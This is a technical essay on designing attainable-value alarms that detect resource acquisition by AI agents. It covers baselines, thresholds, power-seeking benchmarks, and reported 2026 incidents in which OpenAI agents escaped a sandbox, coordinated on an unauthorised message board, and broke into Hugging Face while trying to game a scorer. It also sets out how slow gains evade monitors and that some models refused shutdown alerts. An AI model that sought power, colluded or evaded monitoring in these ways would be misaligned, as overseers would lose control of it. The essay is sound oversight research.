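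Attainable value would test ability. To turn it into a working alarm, a designer must choose the goals, the baseline, how far ahead to look, how to scale and combine the readings, and where to put the threshold. Most choices that prevent one kind of error make another more likely.

### Choosing the goals

Random rewards for complete states keep the designer's assumptions out of the measurement, but they can depend on trivia such as the number of unread messages. Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work against describing the world in too much detail. A system that forecasts online sales, for example, shouldn't model each customer separately. Goals about which jobs are running would cause fewer false alarms than goals about the exact contents of every file. But they would miss any resource that doesn't affect the jobs, which is the blind spot described earlier.

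Krakovna and colleagues sample ten simple goals at a time, each rewarding the agent for reaching one particular state. They argue that harder tasks are often made up of simple ones. For example, an agent that has broken neither of two vases can still do a task that needs both.

This reasoning works less well for gains, at least when each goal concerns a single feature. Suppose the company's assistant has enough money to rent server A or server B, but not both. It can achieve either "A is running" or "B is running". Doubling its budget lets it run both at once, but the attainable value of each goal stays the same. An alarm for acquisition therefore needs some goals that require many things at once, as well as goals for any outcome the overseer already knows to be critical.

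### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. An agent can't evade the alarm by moving slowly, but the comparison counts every change since the start, whoever made it. If the company buys faster servers, the assistant's attainable values rise and the alarm goes off, even though the assistant did nothing.

The overseer can remove this false alarm by comparing against a world in which the assistant never acted, because the new servers arrive in that world too. However, the overseer then has to simulate the company without its assistant, and the simulation becomes less reliable every week.

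Chance events also cause problems. Suppose the IT department gives the assistant the administrator password on one day in ten, at random. If the assistant does nothing, its attainable value for the archive job is 9.0 on those days and 5.9 on the others, or 6.2 on average. On days when it receives the password, the assistant is 2.8 above this average baseline without having acted. On the other days it is 0.3 below, so it could make a small gain unnoticed.

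Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They would compare the agent's effects with what would have happened given the same luck, but find it unclear how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues favour averaging over outside disturbances, because in a chaotic environment any single alternative history differs from the real one for irrelevant reasons. An alarm probably needs to average over background noise but match the luck for rare windfalls such as a password, which an overseer can often look up in the company's records.

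The stepwise baseline, which compares acting now with one step of inaction, needs no long simulation and rarely penalizes the agent for what other people did. But it stops counting a gain once the agent has secured it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. A stepwise penalty with look-ahead applies when the agent opens the door, but after that the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

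Temporary access works the same way. If the assistant takes administrator rights for an hour's repair, a stepwise alarm can register the change only when the assistant takes them, and gives no further warning if the assistant keeps them after the repair. With the never-acted baseline, the reading stays high until the assistant gives up the rights.

Doing nothing can also be a drastic choice. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car will probably crash if its driver does nothing on a highway. If the assistant's job is to keep the servers running, every routine restart looks like a large gain compared with letting them fail. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a better default for the car, such as following the road, but notes that such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task.

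### The off-switch in numbers

Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show why one step of inaction can be too short a baseline for comparison. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 0.996 × 250 = 249.

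| When the agent disables the switch | When the overseer compares the two futures | Value after disabling | Value after waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Immediately | 250 | 249 | 1 |
| Second step, the last chance | Immediately | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| First step | After the shutdown would have happened | 250 | 0 | 250 |

This calculation gives no reward for a step spent waiting. If the agent earned its reward of 1 for the first waiting step, because it is still on, the difference in the first row would be 0. Either way, the immediate comparison misses an agent that disables the switch early but catches one that disables it at the last moment.

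The overseer has to look past the shutdown time to find the full difference, as the complete version of AUP did in the gridworlds. The agents there looked only nine steps ahead, so the same method would show nothing if the shutdown were an hour away. The never-acted baseline would show the full 250 without any look-ahead, but only after the shutdown time had passed and the agent was still running.

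Looking further ahead makes predictions less accurate, and some gains disappear before the comparison takes place. In the standard method, the agent acts once and then does nothing for the rest of the look-ahead. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent can't plan the later steps that should follow its first action. Suppose the assistant obtains an access token that expires after an hour. If the overseer compares the two futures two hours later, they look the same, although the assistant could have used the token to create a permanent account. Comparing at several times and keeping the largest difference would catch both the token and the delayed shutdown, but it would also create more opportunities for estimation errors.

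### Gains, losses and exchanges

AUP and relative reachability are both special cases of one general formula, as Naiff and Goel show:

reading = Σᵢ wᵢ · f( Vᵢ(present position) − Vᵢ(baseline) ),

where Vᵢ is the attainable value of goal i and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. AUP's function f takes the size of the change and ignores its sign. In relative reachability, f counts only losses. An alarm for acquisition would naturally use an f that counts only gains, so that it stays silent when the assistant breaks something or spends its budget.

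Applying f to each goal before summing matters because losses could otherwise cancel gains. Krakovna and colleagues object to empowerment on similar grounds, since an agent could lose access to one state and gain access to another without changing the total. An assistant that spends its whole budget on processors gets worse at some goals and better at others, so the net change could be zero. An overseer who adds up only the gains would detect the new processors.

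However, an alarm that ignores losses can miss suspicious behaviour. When the assistant's script copied a password and deleted the file, the attainable value for the archive job fell from 8.1 back to 5.9. An alarm for any change could react to that fall, but it would react the same way if an administrator removed the file. A reasonable compromise is to let only gains trigger the alarm and to record unexplained losses for somebody to examine.

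### Scaling and combining the readings

Suppose the highest possible attainable value is 250. A rise from 10 to 20 doubles the agent's attainable value but closes about 4% of the gap to the maximum. A rise from 200 to 210 adds 5% but closes 20% of the gap. Dividing the rise by the present value therefore makes an alarm sensitive to a weak agent's first gains, while dividing it by the remaining gap makes the alarm sensitive to a strong agent's later gains, which Turner considers more dangerous. But dividing by the gap also magnifies small errors near the maximum. For an agent at 248, an error of one point is half of the remaining gap.

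Whether the overseer should use the average or the largest reading depends on how a gain spreads across the goals. Suppose there are 30 goals whose readings fluctuate independently by chance, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per step. To limit false alarms to about one in 30,000 steps, the overseer needs a threshold of about 0.37 points for the average or 2.4 points for the largest reading.

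- If one goal rises by 5 points, the average rises by only 0.17 and usually stays below its threshold. The largest reading easily crosses its own.
- If all 30 goals rise by 0.5 points, the average usually crosses its threshold, while the largest reading almost never does.

An overseer can run both alarms at once, but this roughly doubles the number of false alarms. The average loses much of its advantage if one network estimates all the values, because errors shared across the goals' estimates don't cancel out.

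### Many small steps

An agent's attainable value can rise a great deal without rising much in any single step. Suppose a proxy goal gives no reward until the agent controls a second data centre, and then gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent has a reliable plan that takes 400 steps. With a discount factor of 0.996, the attainable value at the start is 250 × 0.996⁴⁰⁰, or about 50. It rises to 250 as the agent carries out the plan, but no step adds more than 1 point. An alarm that requires a rise of 3 points in one step would never go off.

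An alarm that instead added up the rises in attainable value since the start would also accumulate changes caused by other people's actions. If those changes move the value up or down at random, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per step, the typical size of the accumulated drift is 10 points after 400 steps and 100 points after 40,000.

| What triggers the alarm | False alarm within 400 steps | False alarm within 40,000 steps | Detects the 400-step plan |
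|---|---|---|---|
| A rise of 3 points in one step | practically never | practically never | almost never |
| A total rise of 25 points since the start | 1% | 80% | after about 100 steps |
| A running total of 15 points, less 0.1 per step | 0.01% | 1% | after about 100 steps |

The last row uses a method from industrial quality control. At each step, the overseer adds the latest rise to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Random changes then rarely build up, while a steady gain does. But because of the allowance, an agent that gains slowly enough can go undetected for a long time. At 0.05 points per step, it would usually go undetected for 2,000 steps and gain 100 points in that time.

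These figures assume that outside changes are random and independent. On a real network, the changes might all go in one direction, for example when the company steadily adds equipment. The never-acted baseline would remove such a trend if the overseer could simulate that baseline accurately.

### Useful work and the threshold

Turner has argued that a penalty doesn't have to measure impact precisely, provided that catastrophic plans score sufficiently far above reasonable ones. In his model, each plan has a utility between 0 and 1 and an impact of zero or more, and the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

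utility − impact/R.

R is an allowance that developers start very low and gradually raise. Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and catastrophic plans an impact of at least 10. A catastrophic plan can't beat doing nothing until R exceeds 10, because its utility is at most 1. If a reasonable plan's utility is at least 0.3 higher than that of any less useful plan, it beats those plans once R exceeds about 3.3. When R is between about 3.3 and 10, the agent therefore does something useful and nothing catastrophic.

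Designers still have to find a value of R in that range. Lindner and colleagues warn that adjusting the strength of a penalty in fixed steps can take an agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. Doubling R each time won't skip the range, because its top is three times its bottom. The first value of R must also be safe, and Turner suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip.

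An alarm could benefit from the same kind of separation. If every dangerous gain produced a reading at least ten times as high as any legitimate work, a threshold about three times the highest legitimate reading would tolerate a threefold error in either direction. None of the AUP experiments measured whether attainable value provides such a gap. In the company example there is no gap, because a password issued for a repair raises the archive job's value to 9.0, just as a stolen one does. A gain through a subagent can even produce a lower reading than legitimate work.

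An overseer can partly solve the problem by including authorised resources in the baseline. If the repair requires the password, the overseer calculates what the assistant could achieve with it and raises an alarm only for gains beyond 9.0. This lets the assistant do its job but hides any misuse of the password that doesn't bring further gains. The assistant could also escape detection by persuading people to authorise more than it needs.

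The right threshold also depends on how rare dangerous gains are. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a dangerous gain, and an alarm detects 99% of those while going off in 1% of harmless runs. In a million runs, it would go off in about 99 dangerous runs and 9,999 harmless ones. That might be acceptable if each alarm only led somebody to check a log, but not if each one shut down the company's servers.

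### What happens when the alarm goes off

Attainable value rises as soon as the password file becomes readable, so an overseer who uses a starting-state baseline can remove the file instead of stopping the assistant. A false alarm therefore does little harm. The stepwise baseline doesn't give this early warning, because the file is readable whether the assistant acts or waits.

A late alarm may be useless. By the time a system shows a dangerous level of general capability, it may already be able to prevent its own shutdown, as Conitzer (2026) notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Speed is a problem even with present systems. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got online from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI had already improved its security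 after an unreleased model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. After the September incident, it paused training for a second time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

OpenAI's newer monitoring uses classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. It wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

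Stopping a system can be much faster than noticing a problem. In November, OpenAI said that training would halt automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and that its research systems would stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). At one action per second, an agent could take 1,800 actions before an alert that took 30 minutes, and another 35 before it stopped. With a discount factor of 0.996, attainable value covers only about 250 steps, so if an overseer needed half an hour to calculate it, the agent would be far past those steps by the time the result was ready.

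Somebody must also decide what to do after a shutdown. Conitzer warns that if developers immediately restart the system with a slightly looser limit, the original safeguard was pointless. Even if they investigate and fix each problem, he expects that a danger nobody anticipated will eventually appear. Competition and dependence add to the pressure to raise the limit.

Conitzer's own proposal gives the AI a reason to set off the tripwire by making shutdown its primary goal. The developers put the AI in a weak inner sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. Any dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way to reach the button. For example, visiting a certain public website could shut the AI down, so if it ever gained unrestricted web access, it would visit that site. An AI too weak to reach the button would pursue its secondary goal of being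 helpful.

This amounts to using shutdown as a single proxy goal and letting the agent show that it can achieve that goal. The overseer doesn't have to estimate attainable value, and the agent has no reason to hide its new ability. But developers still have to think of every dangerous ability and connect each one to the button. The proposal also depends on training the AI to have shutdown as its goal, and Conitzer acknowledges that training may produce a system that only appears to have that goal.

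### Tripwires in safety frameworks

In AI policy, a tripwire is a capability level that triggers commitments the developer made in advance. The Carnegie Endowment suggests one demanding test for such a level, in which a model must guide an amateur through a harmless project as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

Twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Such policies cover capabilities including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help, is the closest of these to open-ended resource acquisition because the copies need computers to run on.

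AI companies set different thresholds, but none of those in the summaries cited here is an amount of money, computing power or access that an agent has acquired. In 2025, Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, along with an "autonomy checkpoint" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It named autonomous replication only as a capability that might need a threshold later, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category, separate from the tracked categories that have thresholds, according to a comparison by the software vendor Future AGI (2026). Future AGI also reports that Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 covers resistance to shutdown and adds lower "tracked" levels that give an earlier signal.

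Cybersecurity is where a model has most clearly crossed a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its framework in August, when it first suspected that Astra had reached this level, but it also paused work on the model and made the new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

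A capability test of this kind resembles an estimate of attainable value for a goal that people chose for its importance. Testers give the model a standard set of tools and try to find out how well it can do. The result describes the model, so it does not change when one running copy obtains an administrator password. An attainable-value alarm would respond to the password because it measures the agent's present situation as well as its skill. Capability tests could complement the alarm by showing which models need one and which goals it should include.

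Developers also have trouble choosing thresholds. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related capabilities. When measurements are uncertain, Anthropic treats a model as over the threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below. The overseer of the company's assistant could do the same by adding a margin for estimation error to every reading, but would have to accept more false alarms.

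## What tests on language-model agents show

An attainable-value alarm needs information that is hard to get for a language-model agent. Calculating V∗ requires a list of states, a rule for how actions change them, and a way to find the best plan for each goal. All three are available in a gridworld but not in a company network, where the state includes every file and every employee's inbox, and nobody can write down how the IT department will answer each request. Testers could train a neural network to estimate the values, as in SafeLife, but a million training steps per goal on a live company network would be slow, expensive and risky.

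Testers usually write a finite list of worrying behaviours or scenarios, run the agent, and have a judge, often another language model, check the transcript against the list. The list resembles a set of proxy goals because testers fix it in advance and hope that an agent gaining power in an unforeseen way will also do something on it.

Unlike attainable value, though, the list records what an agent did, not what it could now do. The judge has nothing to flag if the company's assistant finds a password file and leaves it alone, but it does flag a failed attempt to steal a password. (The empowerment estimator that responded to GPT-4o's logins needed no list, but it also worked from what the agent did.)

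### SysAdmin

Azarm and Wei compare a model's actions to the minimum access its task requires. One task is to make a server accept only cryptographic keys for remote login. The model may use administrator rights to do this, but it exceeds the task if it also adds its own key to the administrator account. The judge checks for resource acquisition, self-preservation, increased autonomy, modification of the environment and strategic concealment.

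The researchers tested seven models. In each run, a model worked through the same ten tasks in the same order, in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. There were ten runs in each of four conditions:

- no added pressure
- a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests
- a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts
- both the threat and the notice.

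Each model was given 400 tasks, for a total of 2,800. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. It flagged 51 of the tasks, and human reviewers upheld 40 of those flags. After a correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 24 of the 51 flags. It often started the next task in the queue without instructions, and Azarm and Wei attribute some of this to hallucination rather than power-seeking. The correction subtracts a little under half a percentage point from each model's rate, which assumes that false flags were equally common for all models. If all 11 rejected flags were Gemini's, its rate would be 3.3%. Resource acquisition was rare, with an average score of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.024 for modification of the environment.

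The correction also assumes that the judge missed nothing. Reviewers checked a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time. The researchers extended this result to all 2,749 unflagged tasks. But finding no misses in a sample of 51 is compatible with a miss rate of more than 5%, or about 150 missed cases, nearly four times the number upheld.

To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can detect open power-seeking when it can also read the model's written reasoning. The test didn't measure how often the judge would detect an agent that hid its purpose or took only slightly more access than it needed.

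The rates excluded some relevant behaviour. The judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and refusals to stop went into a separate category. When the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, telling a model to abandon its task, GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the alerts. The models said the alert might be fake. Opus pointed out that it had arrived as a user message, but the researchers had no way to send a system message mid-conversation. The refusals may therefore have been misplaced caution, but an overseer interested in control would still want them in the main result.

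### What zero findings can exclude

The judge flagged none of Grok 4 Fast's 400 tasks. If the model had the same independent chance p of seeking power in each task, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p is above about 0.75%, so the result would rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.75% would still produce about 7,500 cases in a million tasks.

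The tasks weren't independent, however, because every session ran the same ten in one conversation on one machine. The limit therefore depends on what counts as a separate observation.

| Separate observation | Number | Highest rate compatible with zero findings |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 400 | 0.75% of tasks |
| One session of ten tasks | 40 | 7.2% of sessions |
| One kind of task | 10 | 26% of kinds of task |

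The last row applies if a model's behaviour depends mainly on the kind of task, because repeating the same ten tasks 40 times then gives little information about an eleventh. All three limits hold only for a perfect judge, and would roughly double if the judge caught only half of the cases.

Grok 4 Fast may also have had few opportunities to misbehave. It usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all seven models, the judge flagged 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. The judge might therefore flag a more persistent version of the model much more often.

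### Scenarios with a harmful option

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts models under more deliberate pressure. Each scenario offers a safe tool and a harmful one. The model is told that either would complete the task and is explicitly warned about the harmful tool's consequences. The safe tool then returns errors, while messages add pressure such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or an opportunity for more autonomy. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes autonomous replication.

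Under pressure in PropensityBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools, compared with its 5.6% rate in SysAdmin. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a low rate in one setting is weak evidence about behavior in another. A model could always do the task properly in SysAdmin, at least in principle, whereas PropensityBench blocked the proper route.

Small changes to a scenario can affect results just as much. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools and the warnings stayed the same. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from Hopman and colleagues' study of scheming, which included resource acquisition. Removing a single tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

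PropensityBench doesn't need a judge to interpret a long transcript, because the testers write the harmful option themselves. For the same reason, it can't detect a form of acquisition that the testers didn't think of. The tools are simulated, so the model gains no actual power by choosing one.

InstrumentalEval tests for signs of instrumental convergence in a model's responses. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it and 43 other benchmarks to evaluate an automatic detector of alignment failures. They class InstrumentalEval's labels, which come from a language-model judge, as unvalidated. Their three other tests of power-seeking give a model two options in a scene from a game. A choice can increase an agent's power without appearing to, and the correct label in these tests depends on notes about each option's consequences. The detector doesn't see those notes.

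A detector's sensitivity is also hard to measure when a benchmark contains few positive cases. Guo and colleagues left six of their 44 benchmarks out of the averages because each had fewer than five positive or fewer than five negative cases. If a benchmark has four cases of power-seeking, a detector that misses half of such cases still has a 6% chance of catching all four.

### Testing the ability to acquire resources

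RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests capability, so it comes closer to measuring attainable value. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computers to run it on, installing a copy there and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

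AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real ones.

Scores on separate tasks don't directly measure an agent's ability to replicate. If each of four stages worked 60% of the time, independently, all four would work in 13% of attempts. But an agent that can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would be enough to give it that chance.

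*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tests the stages together and reports the first demonstration in which a model broke into a machine and installed a complete working copy of a model there as part of one process. This is much stronger evidence about acquisition than separate scores for each stage, but testers still have to choose the route in advance. A low score on either test also gives only a lower bound on attainable value, because the model may have missed a better plan.

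### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program using a specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into this way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer instead, and their search led them to attack Hugging Face.

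METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table compares what the agents gained with the categories in SysAdmin. It includes gains the agents made inside OpenAI's own systems in June, before the attack. No one ran SysAdmin's judge on these agents, so the second column is an inference from the definitions.

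| What the agents gained | SysAdmin category that covers it |
|---|---|
| Internet access from a closed environment | Increased autonomy |
| Use of an outside computer and other people's credentials | Resource acquisition |
| Administrator-level control of some Hugging Face systems | Increased autonomy |
| A lasting administrator account on an OpenAI system | Self-preservation |
| A way to falsify records of their own actions | Strategic concealment |
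| A channel for communicating with other agents | None |
| The work, tools and discoveries of hundreds of other agents | None |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems, including credentials from a security-monitoring tool. A judge comparing these actions with the minimum access the task required should have easily noticed the excess.

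SysAdmin's judge might still have put the agents' actions in the wrong category, because it assigns each behaviour to only one. When GPT-5.2 built a fake copy of a website to pass a test, the judge noted the changes to the system but scored the whole episode as specification gaming, which doesn't count towards the power-seeking rate. The break-in had a similar motive. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 also had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and the agents that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. An attainable-value measurement would avoid the problem of classifying motives, because it doesn't depend on them.

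#### Gains that were not on the list

Agents created the message board using the permissions they already had for installing software, so comparing their access with the minimum needed for the task would have shown no excess. RepliBench's four stages don't include recruiting other agents either. Azarm and Wei cite a list of risks that includes "multi-agent dynamics", but they tested each model alone.

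Yet the board may have been the most important gain. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others that had little computing budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget.

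In principle, an agent's attainable value would include any help it could get by asking, but an estimator trained on records of isolated agents would have had no examples of such help. As with subagents, calculating attainable value for one agent would leave out what the others could do independently of that agent. The notes, tools and stolen credentials remained useful to the group after the agents that produced them stopped running.

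The board also shows that the assumption of independent tasks can fail badly. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and within hours this changed what hundreds of others did. Of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some time, more than 90% joined the attack. Hundreds of uneventful runs by separate agents would have given little warning of this.

#### The alarms that went off

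OpenAI did get warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board. They advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it failed, and the resulting investigation found an unauthorised administrator account.

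OpenAI shut down the compromised store, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't recognise how significant it was that agents were communicating with each other. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave each other messages.
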